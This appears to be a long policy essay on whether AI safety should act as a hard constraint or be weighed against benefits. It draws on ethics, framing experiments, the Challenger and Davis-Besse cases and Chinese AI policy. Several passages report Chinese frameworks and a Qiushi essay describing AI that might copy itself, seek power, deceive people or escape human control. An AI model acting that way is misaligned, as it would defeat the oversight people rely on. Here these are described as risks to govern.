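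One difficulty is deciding how cautious a reasonable person can be. Buchak gives only clear cases, such as someone who decides against pursuing music despite a 98% chance of success, which she considers unreasonably timid. But she shows that even when some people gain and others bear the risk, this doesn't by itself require treating safety as a limit. Her rule is still a form of weighing, so a large enough benefit can justify some risk of disaster.

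### Limits chosen by weighing

A more general argument for weighing is that any usable limit tolerates some risk, and deciding how much risk to accept involves weighing. If the limit came from weighing, it is hard to see why anyone should keep to it when weighing a particular case gives a different answer.

The best reply is that there can be good reason not to weigh again once a limit has been set. Suppose an airline sets the minimum visibility for landing by comparing the cost of diverted flights with the risk of a crash. Joseph Raz would call the rule a "protected reason". It gives the pilot a reason to divert when visibility is below the minimum, and it means that reasons for landing, such as passengers' missed connections, no longer count as they usually would. The airline has good reason to adopt the rule because a tired pilot who wants to get home is likely to judge the risk badly.

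Waldron (2010) makes a similar point about the legal ban on torture in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*. He writes that lawmakers made some rights absolute because people would be tempted to rethink them in times of panic, insecurity and anger. This defence works only if the people who set the limit could judge better than the people who have to apply it. If the airline has since installed better landing equipment, the old minimum may be too strict. That is a reason to revise the rule between flights, but it doesn't justify a pilot ignoring the rule during a flight.

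### Threshold deontology

Threshold deontologists agree with absolutists that an act can be wrong even if it would have the best consequences, but they think that constraints give way when keeping them would be costly enough. In the standard example, someone has hidden a nuclear device, and the authorities can save the people it threatens only by torturing an innocent person. If the threshold lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand, they may not torture that person to save two people, but they may do so to save a thousand. (The thresholds in the example of the two skiers concerned the probability of breaking a rule. This one concerns the cost of keeping it.)

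The philosopher Larry Alexander has objected to any such threshold. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, sums up his worry as the charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". If the threshold is a thousand lives, why not nine hundred or two thousand? Neither respect for the innocent person nor concern for the number of lives explains the choice, since the first seems to forbid torture in every case and the second would already permit it to save two people. So defenders appear to have added the threshold only to avoid an embarrassing conclusion.

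A sharp threshold also has strange effects in cases just below it. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least a thousand lives, and 999 people are in danger. Killing one innocent person would save them all, but it is forbidden. If you first push one more person into danger, the killing becomes permissible, and it saves everyone in danger, including the person you pushed.

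Defenders can answer part of the charge by saying that the threshold is vague. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but children and adults still differ. A vague threshold has no exact number to explain, and putting one more person in danger wouldn't clearly change whether the constraint applies. Defenders still have to explain why the constraint can be overridden at all. They can naturally answer that the people in danger have claims too, and that a constraint which ignored enough of those claims would no longer express respect for persons, but that sounds like weighing one set of claims against another.

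Some defenders use a sliding scale, on which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a snail takes much less to justify than stepping on a baby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be possible to show that this version always gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts, in which case the constraint would amount to a heavy weight.

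Threshold deontology nonetheless differs from weighing in everyday cases, because below the threshold no benefit justifies breaking the constraint. That difference depends on being able to tell roughly where the threshold lies, since someone who never states it can claim in any emergency that the cost of keeping the constraint has become high enough to justify breaking it.

### Waldron's critique of the image of balance

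After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people who otherwise disagreed about counterterrorism agreed that governments had to balance liberty against security. Waldron examined this way of talking in his 2003 essay "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance", later a chapter of *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*. He accepts that great danger may justify giving up some liberty, but argues that the image of a balance conceals what the trade involves.

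When people weigh security against liberty, it is often unclear what they are weighing. "Security" can mean physical safety alone, or it can include everything people want to be secure in possessing, such as their constitutional rights. In the broader sense, security includes liberty, so liberty counts on both sides. Michaelsen adds that giving the police more power may protect people against terrorists but leaves them less secure against the state. Sanchez (2011) objects to weighing everything on a single scale because that assumes somebody has already worked out how to compare very different interests.

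The image of a balance also hides the fact that the people who lose liberty may not be the ones who gain safety. When you wear a seat belt, you give up a little freedom and become safer yourself. Airport screening is similar, since every passenger gives up some freedom and gains some safety. But Waldron also describes an airline removing Muslim men from a flight because a passenger complained after seeing them pray before it. The men lose their liberty, and the other passengers gain whatever safety results. Some people can also lose their own safety when others are being protected. In July 2005, London police who were looking for terrorists shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent electrician.

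A defender of weighing could reply that politics always creates winners and losers. Waldron agrees, citing a new highway that ruins the restaurants along the old road. But he argues that rights are supposed to limit what a community may demand of any individual, so the community can't treat them as one more thing to trade. Another reply is that the potential victims of terrorism have rights too. Macdonald (2009) observes in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* that the question then becomes one about conflicts between rights, and the image of a balance helps little with those.

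Finally, giving up liberty may not bring the promised security. Waldron suspects that many who call for a new balance have little idea what difference their measures would make, and that giving up liberties can appeal to people because it symbolizes action. Macdonald describes a power Britain created after the 2001 attacks to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against it in December 2004. The government was not detaining British suspects in the same way, so the judges concluded that detaining the foreigners could not be strictly necessary. The detainees had lost their liberty for no demonstrated gain in security.

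Someone who weighs carefully could accept most of Waldron's critique and respond by defining what they are comparing, recording who gains and who loses, and asking for evidence that a measure works. Only his argument about rights supports a limit, and it depends on the losers having a right to what they lose. His other points are reasons to distrust a claim of balance until someone provides those details.

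### Is the trade-off a false dichotomy?

On the complement view, safety and progress don't conflict, so there is no need to choose between weighing safety and treating it as a limit. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) apply this view to AI in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, written mainly for governments of emerging economies. They argue that presenting AI safety and innovation as a trade-off is a "false dichotomy" that harms development. Their reasons are that safety measures prevent expensive failures and that users adopt technology they trust.

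*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) gives the evidence in more detail. It reports that a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP, and that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. The two African figures can't both be right, because $4.12 billion is well under 1% of the continent's combined GDP of more than $2 trillion. Still, the Costa Rican case shows that neglecting security can be very expensive.

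Their example of trust is M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users. This supports the claim that safeguards can help a technology spread, but it doesn't show that waiting for them has no drawbacks. Kenya's central bank allowed M-PESA to start in 2007, years before the country had detailed regulations for mobile payments, but required the company to hold customers' money in trust.

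The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost over $2 billion and never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues attribute this to ignoring local risks, and better planning might have produced a plant that was both safe and useful. But once the plant was built, the government faced a trade-off, because refusing to run it over doubts about its safety meant giving up the electricity.

Economists describe the difference with a frontier, the set of points at which you can't get more of one good without giving up some of another. Below the frontier, you can have more of both. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that governments are usually at the frontier between security and liberty, because they rarely overlook ways to improve one without reducing the other. Macdonald disagrees. He notes, for example, that 95% of the shipping containers entering the United States went uninspected, although inspecting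 more of them would have improved security without reducing anyone's liberty (it would have taken money and time). If AI policy is also below its frontier, Wiaterek and Perlo are right that many safety investments are worth making even for someone who cares only about growth.

The complement framing is harder to apply when delay does harm. Suppose a hospital can start using an AI system to detect tuberculosis now, or wait six months to test it on local patients. If the system works as well as it did elsewhere, it will find 200 cases a month that the doctors would miss, so waiting would leave 1,200 people undiagnosed for longer. If it works badly on local patients, starting now could send sick people home untreated and make others reluctant to trust the next system. The hospital can't know how well the system works on its patients until it has done the test.

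Wiaterek and Perlo could say that testing does more good than harm in the long run because it builds trust. That may well be true, but showing it requires weighing the later gains against the earlier losses. The losses and gains also fall on different people, as in Waldron's airline case. A patient who goes undiagnosed in March gets nothing from the greater trust of patients two years later. Benjamin Wittes noticed the same return to balancing in counterterrorism. In Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance*, he quotes a speech in which President Obama denied that Americans had to sacrifice either security or values, and remarks that the metaphor of balance keeps "rising out of the ashes of its very rejection".

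Wiaterek and Perlo also call safety a prerequisite for lasting development. If they mean this literally, the hospital must wait until it has tested the system, and safety is a constraint. If the hospital may start using the system before then because many patients need a diagnosis, it is weighing safety against other benefits. Hospitals would face this choice less often if they invested in tests early enough, but a hospital that hasn't still has to choose.

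## How could wording change what an organisation decides?

The hospital with the untested tuberculosis system could adopt the rule "start unless tests show that the system is unsafe" or the rule "don't start until tests show that it is safe". These rules place the burden of proof differently, so they require different things. Wording might also change how people apply a rule even when its requirements stay the same. The wording of an AI company's safety policy could affect its decisions in at least five ways, each of which implies a prediction that evidence could contradict.

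- Burden of proof: people who have to show that a model is safe will stop more often than people who have to show that it is dangerous, even if both groups have the same test results.
- Default: work will stop more often if stopping is what happens when nobody decides, for example because managers are still arguing when a deadline passes.
- Veto: a safety team will have more influence under a constraint, because it only has to establish that a model fails the requirement. Under a balance, managers can accept everything the team tells them and still conclude that the benefits are larger.
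- Visibility: managers will be slower to relax a standard if they have to change a published limit than if they can quietly revise an estimate.
- Redefinition: as a model approaches a threshold, people will reinterpret the threshold or the tests so that the model stays below it. (Anthropic has claimed that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached one.) This would make a constraint weaker than it looks, whereas the other four routes mostly favour constraints.

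### Experiments on wording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The students preferred the certain option by 72% to 28%. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. The first programme meant that 400 people would die for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

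The experiment shows that wording can change a decision when the facts are identical, but it compares gains with losses rather than a balance with a constraint. Another of their findings is closer to the subject. People value eliminating a risk more than reducing it by the same amount, so they would pay more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 2% to 1%. The description alone can make a risk seem eliminated. In a study Tversky and Kahneman cite, a vaccine halved the chance of catching a disease, from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when the researchers described it as fully effective against one of two equally likely strains than as effective in half of all cases.

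A safety requirement could give managers the impression that a risk is gone. A model that meets a 1% limit may still carry a risk of almost 1%, but managers who hear that it has "met the requirement" may overlook easy ways to reduce the risk further. Managers who weigh safety against other goals have a reason to keep looking, since any easy reduction in risk improves the balance.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people treat simultaneous decisions separately even when the decisions affect each other. They offered 150 people two choices between gambles, and 73% picked a pair that gave them, in total, a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another pair would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When 86 other people saw the totals, all chose the better pair. A company that approves its releases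 one at a time could miss their combined risk in the same way, whether it treats safety as a balance or a constraint.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) found that a single word can also change which policies people suggest. They gave 485 students a report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it, but the statistics were the same. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the "beast" group suggested measures such as more police or harsher punishment, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. Most of the others suggested social reforms. In a second experiment with 253 people, the two reports differed by only one word, and the figures were 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus".

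The metaphor's position in the report mattered too. In two further experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people which issue they would investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor came at the start, about 40% of the "beast" group and 22% of the "virus" group chose the police or the prisons. When it came at the end, it had no significant effect. This suggests that people used the metaphor to interpret the facts that followed, although few seemed to realise it. In the first experiment, only 3% named the metaphor as the part that had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

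Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), a follow-up by other researchers, found no effect of the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, found the effect again in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), when people chose from a list of solutions. Their *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies but that the metaphors still had some influence. Because the effect depends so much on the materials and both successes came from the original researchers, it would be unwise to expect much from one word in a company's policy.

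*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of public texts and interviews with technology professionals, identifies three main debates over how to frame AI, and whether to slow it down or speed it up is central to one of them. The available experiments on AI mostly measure what the public wants. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals, which varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference for safety was weaker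 among people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs, who probably resemble AI executives more than the average respondent does. In China it was not statistically significant.

These proposals presented safety and innovation as alternatives, so every respondent was already doing something like balancing the two. The survey therefore can't show whether people would decide differently if a proposal called safety a precondition.

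Wording could matter less or more in a company's decisions than in laboratory experiments. Most participants in experiments answer alone, once, about an imaginary problem. Managers decide in groups, with money at stake, and colleagues may point out that two descriptions mean the same thing. But managers also work under the same policy for years, so a small bias could affect many decisions.

### Values people refuse to trade

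Constraint wording might have a larger effect if it led employees to regard safety as something they should never trade. In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues defined such "sacred values" as those that a community treats as having "infinite and transcendental significance", which rules out comparing them with ordinary goods (quoted in Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues). When Tetlock's group proposed exchanging sacred values for money, participants reacted with moral outrage and tried to reaffirm their own commitment to the values, a response called "moral cleansing".

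In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described a similar idea. They proposed that protected values express absolute rules about actions rather than concern for consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to destroy a species, for example, may object about as strongly to destroying one species as to destroying five. Like Nozick's side constraints, these rules apply especially to a person's own actions.

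An employee who felt this way about safety would be hard to persuade with revenue forecasts, so any veto they held would be more effective. But people don't always hold protected values as firmly as they claim. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* found the expected indifference to quantity with one method of measuring preferences but not with another. In other experiments, people objected less when a violation was small or improbable, and AI companies usually have to decide about improbable harms.

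In one experiment in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), some people were also more willing to sacrifice these values to prevent a loss than to make a gain. Managers who would refuse to release a model that might be unsafe for an extra billion dollars might therefore release it if they thought waiting would lose them a billion dollars' worth of existing customers.

Treating safety as sacred also makes choosing a limit awkward. Any usable limit allows some risk, and people who find it outrageous to trade safety for other goals may prefer to leave the limit vague.

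### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident investigated how NASA came to approve the launch.

The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch was about 26°F (−3°C). George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Its managers asked for a private discussion, during which one of them told Bob Lund,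 the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol withdrew its objection.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. But that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had the same impression. He had seen a lot of soot behind the seals after a cold launch in 1985, but there had also been some after a launch at 75°F. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he didn't have the data. Because the engineers now had to show that the seals would fail, the gaps in his data became a reason to launch, when under the usual standard they would have been a reason to wait.

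This is good evidence that the burden of proof can affect a decision, but it comes from people explaining themselves after a disaster. Another Thiokol manager, Jerry Mason, said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking. The commission also blamed poor communication. NASA's most senior managers never heard about Thiokol's objection, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

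The case also shows that a written rule can do little on its own. NASA's procedures still required contractors to certify in writing that their equipment was ready, but the people on the call that evening behaved as though contractors had to prove it was not ready.

The same thing had been happening more slowly with another rule. In July 1985, after a backup seal had eroded in flight, NASA placed a formal "launch constraint" on later missions. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, had the authority to waive it and did so for six flights in a row. The officials who ran the final reviews for Challenger did not know about the constraint or the waivers. As the visibility hypothesis predicts, a published limit may be harder to relax than an estimate, but only if someone who might object finds out about the exceptions.

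No one from NASA's safety staff was in a position to object either. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and the team that made the main decisions during the countdown didn't include one.

### Drift towards the boundary

Six waivers in a row suggest that the people involved had gradually stopped seeing the seals as a reason not to fly. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general model of how this happens. He pictured the people in an organisation as moving within three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third an accident may occur.

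Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods to reduce their workload. Both pressures tend to move people towards the safety boundary. People try small variations in how they work, keep the ones that save time or money, and usually suffer no harm. In a system with several layers of protection, breaching one layer has no visible effect, so nobody learns how close an accident is. How far each person can safely go also depends on what others have done to the remaining layers.

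Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, loading, passengers and schedule had each tried to keep their own costs down, and none could easily see how their decisions combined.

If he is right, an AI company could redefine a threshold without bad faith or even a decision to do so. It could replace a slow test with a quicker one, then accept a slightly worse result because the last model caused no trouble. The same pressures would affect a company that weighs safety against other goals, since its managers could gradually lower their estimates of harm.

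Rasmussen prefers to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people who work near it, and let them learn to cope there. This supports stating limits explicitly. He is less optimistic about leaving a wider margin, because people tend to adapt and use it up. That is a problem for the buffers some AI companies place below their capability thresholds. If managers learn that entering the buffer has never led to harm, they may start to treat it as ordinary working space. Safety campaigns can push people back from the boundary, but he thinks the effect lasts only as long as the campaign does.

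Rasmussen's model is plausible, but his evidence comes largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such cases can't show how often organisations under the same pressure stay safe. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described, but because it starts from his assumptions, it mainly shows that they are consistent with each other.

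### Reactors that must shut down within hours

Nuclear power makes its limits more explicit than most industries do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* sets out two main kinds of limit for reactors in the United States. Safety limits apply to important measured quantities, such as pressure and temperature. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives permission. Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment or performance that a plant needs to run safely. If a plant doesn't meet one, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the plant's licence allows.

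These remedies often come with a deadline. Suppose a backup cooling system fails at noon on Monday and the operator has 72 hours to repair it. If it still doesn't work at noon on Thursday, and the licence gives no other instruction, the general shutdown rule applies. According to the NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, which explains the rule for one reactor design, the operator then has 37 hours, including one to prepare, to bring the reactor from full operation to cold shutdown. That makes the deadline 1 a.m. on Saturday. Because shutdown is the default, nobody has to prove on Thursday that the plant is dangerous.

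The rule still leaves some room for judgement. It doesn't require a shutdown where one wouldn't help. For example, if the water in the pool for used fuel is too low, the right response is to stop moving fuel. For most systems, an operator may also start up a reactor with some equipment out of service after assessing and managing the risk, and doesn't have to document the assessment. But the regulator decides beforehand where operators may use this discretion, and prohibits it for a few especially important systems. The deadlines are also a compromise, because an orderly shutdown puts less stress on the reactor and gives the electricity grid time to adjust.

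### Davis-Besse

The limits worked less well at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, because the danger was hard to measure. In August 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. If a nozzle broke off, the reactor could lose cooling water. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The owner of Davis-Besse wanted to wait until the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but in late November they accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

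The GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that during the shutdown the owner found a pineapple-sized cavity in the vessel's steel lid. It called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. He also found that the agency seemed to have adopted an informal rule of requiring "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, quoted both findings and rejected them in a reply on behalf of the commission. He wrote that the NRC considers costs only after it has ensured adequate protection of the public, which clearly treats safety as a constraint. He added that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern that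 ruled out running the plant until February, that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, and that the staff had not known about the corrosion that caused the cavity.

Meserve's last point is a fair defence against criticism made in hindsight. But the staff had disagreed about the order itself. Long wrote in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* that he was one of three reviewers who voted to issue it.

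This record makes it hard to tell how much cost mattered. Staff could have sincerely believed that the plant met the safety requirement, but believed it more readily because a shutdown was expensive. An agency committed to putting safety first must still decide how much evidence it needs before concluding that a plant is safe.

The deadline also became harder to defend as it approached. People are most easily persuaded that a threshold is arbitrary when they are about to exceed it, and the NRC had chosen 31 December for practical reasons, to give plants five months to arrange an inspection. According to the inspector general, staff then had to explain why that date was any safer than 1 January, and they couldn't.

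The operating limits did not settle the matter either, because a strict limit on something nobody can detect leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to enforce it. Leakage from the reactor's cooling system through the cracked nozzles would have broken the plant's licence conditions, but Meserve acknowledged that staff could not base an order on such a violation without a known leak. The agency could have relied on other grounds. Reviewers at the NRC later recommended stronger leakage requirements so that operators could distinguish this kind of leak from others.

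AI companies test for dangerous abilities indirectly, so they are usually closer to this situation than to that of an operator reading a pressure gauge. A company can choose something easier to measure, as xAI did with its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions, but a model might pass that test and still give dangerous help that the questions don't cover. Companies also generally decide for themselves when to resume. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operator needs the NRC's permission to restart it. But even the NRC let Davis-Besse run for another six weeks when it had the power to close the plant and had already drafted the order.

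## What does Chinese policy mean by pairing development with safety?

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, it must assess the safety of the service and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. But Chinese policy documents usually pair safety with development, in set phrases that officials reuse across documents. They seldom present safety as something a company must establish before it may develop AI.

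### Two phrases, and a word with two meanings

One phrase, 统筹发展和安全, literally means "plan development and security as a whole", though translators usually write "coordinate development and security". The other, 发展和安全并重, means "give equal weight to development and security".

The word translated as "safety", 安全 (*anquan*), can also mean security. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that this blurs the distinctions between frontier risk, public safety and regime security. A reader who sees only "AI safety" in a translation may think of tests for biological weapons when the writer had political rumours in mind.

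"Equal weight" sounds like the balance framing, but it doesn't set an exchange rate between development and safety. An official who gives both equal weight still has to decide how much safety would justify delaying a product by a year. "Coordinate" is vaguer, since it makes the planner responsible for both goods without implying either a balance or a complement. Official explanations tend to add the complement framing. A government white paper of May 2025 described China's approach to national security as "consolidating security in development while seeking development in security" (Lau, 2025). Lau also lists "virtuous interaction" between development and security among the standard demands of Xi Jinping's government.

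The pairing comes from national security policy and is older than the current concern with AI. In a 2016 speech about the internet, Xi called security the precondition (前提) of development, and development the guarantee of security. The first half alone would make security a constraint, but the second makes the dependence mutual, so an official could cite the speech for holding a project back or for pressing ahead with it. China's Cybersecurity Law, also from 2016, gives equal weight to network security and the spread of information technology. In 2017 the Communist Party's congress report called coordinating development and security a major principle of government.

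In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati describes the relationship between security and development in Chinese texts about AI from this tradition as "at once reinforcing and competing". That seems right, and it means the phrases pairing them can't alone settle a case in which the two compete.

### The phrases in AI policy since 2023

The phrase "equal weight" entered China's rules on generative AI while the CAC was relaxing them. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, recount how the CAC's April 2023 draft would have made developers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. After scholars published objections and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, the CAC issued a softer final version in July 2023. It requires developers to take effective measures to improve their training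 data, but not to guarantee the result. It also adds Article 3, under which the state gives equal weight to development and security and combines promoting innovation with governing by law.

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles addressed to other governments. It repeats the commitment to give development and safety equal weight and adds that AI should always remain under human control. MIRI, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, collected similar statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one from July 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". That ability would be valuable, but he did not say who would press the button or what would count as a critical moment.

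The CAC has since overseen three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is written by the standards committee TC260 and is guidance rather than law. Its description of how people might lose control of AI has become more alarming with each version. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises the first two. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. In 2025 they added that its intelligence might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap, and adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement. The committee writes that whether the trend's speed and direction will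 exceed human control calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), which a company can exercise without stopping anything.

The first sentence of the third version's principles ranks the two goals in three ways: it gives equal weight to development and security, makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and makes preventing safety risks the "starting point and end point" (出发点和落脚点) of the work. A sceptic could take "first priority" to mean that development comes before safety. A more charitable reader could answer that the Party has long called development its first priority, so the words may be little more than habit. On either reading, an official deciding on a particular model could cite the sentence in support of any decision.

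The methods in the framework's third version suggest weighing safety against development. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, this version puts more emphasis than its predecessors on grading risks and matching measures to the grade. A researcher at a state institute told the broadcaster that China also uses supervised trials, known as sandboxes, to give innovators room to make mistakes and correct them. That approach is sensible for a faulty customer-service bot but poorly suited to a catastrophe, because nobody may get the chance to correct the mistake.

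Binding rules may follow. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law. China has no such law yet, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the news outlet Caixin (财新网). Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. If those standards cover training, they could address risks that rules on public launches miss. But Wang didn't say whether they would require companies to keep records, run tests or stop work.

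### The *Qiushi* essay

Two weeks later the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), in which 青原 (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. The essay adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The same post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

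青原 combines the two framings in a single sentence, recommending that governments hold to the "bottom-line consensus" of coordinating development and security, leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and draw safety red lines that nobody may cross. Such a red line is a constraint, and here it covers a frontier risk, but 青原 doesn't say where any of the lines should be. 青原 also asks countries to give up black-and-white thinking and "calibrate the balance" through practice, which is hard to reconcile with absolute red lines.

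Because the great powers distrust each other, 青原 suggests that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a realistic way to build trust, but it leaves the most serious danger in the essay for later, and 青原 never calls for slowing down.

When Amodei did call for that in September, the foreign ministry described his essay as "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". According to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026), these attacks were mostly about how Amodei had written about China, since he had also asked for tighter limits on its access to chips. Elsewhere in China's technology and policy circles, people were sceptical of his motives or doubted that the plan would work. Some influential members of the AI policy community said in conversation that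 they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. So the official reaction is weak evidence of how China would answer a slowdown proposal without the chip controls. Still, no official Chinese text from these years commits anyone to a pause over frontier risk.

### What a company must do before it launches a chatbot

The CAC does have a firm precondition. A company may not legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the CAC and met the regulator's standards. Under the 2023 measures, companies whose services have "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The procedure is called 备案, literally "putting on record", but China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, describes it as a test.

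Standards issued in 2025 require developers to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", including content that undermines national unity or social stability, top the list. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. A body involved in drafting the standards helped write one set of sample questions, which tests whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

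TC260 set exact limits in an earlier version of the requirements, issued in February 2024. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the question bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. Even this constraint therefore allows some risk. In the same document, TC260 told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but set no test or pass mark for them.

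The effects were visible when China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Responses from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and instead praised the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's model listed some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

The filing regime does well on the six questions for pause commitments. It stops public launch until the service passes, the trigger is partly numerical, and the decision is made by a regulator that is outside the company and has legal authority. Its main weakness is scope. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public, which leaves the same gap for training and internal use as the White House commitments do.

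It is less clear how often the rule holds a service back. Singer and Sheehan report that companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. These figures cover only successful filings and don't show how many companies failed, changed their models first or never applied.

### Why political content and not loss of control?

Part of the explanation is what China's leaders fear most. Creemers wrote in 2024 that managing risk came first in China's approach to new technology, particularly where it threatened the integrity of the regime. A September 2026 essay on six kinds of AI risk by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, which Lee discusses, fits this account. Chen began with political security, warning that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but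 not slower development. Lee describes security in Chen's account as "the political condition that allows development and adoption to continue". Security in this sense is fully a constraint, but one that protects the Party's authority.

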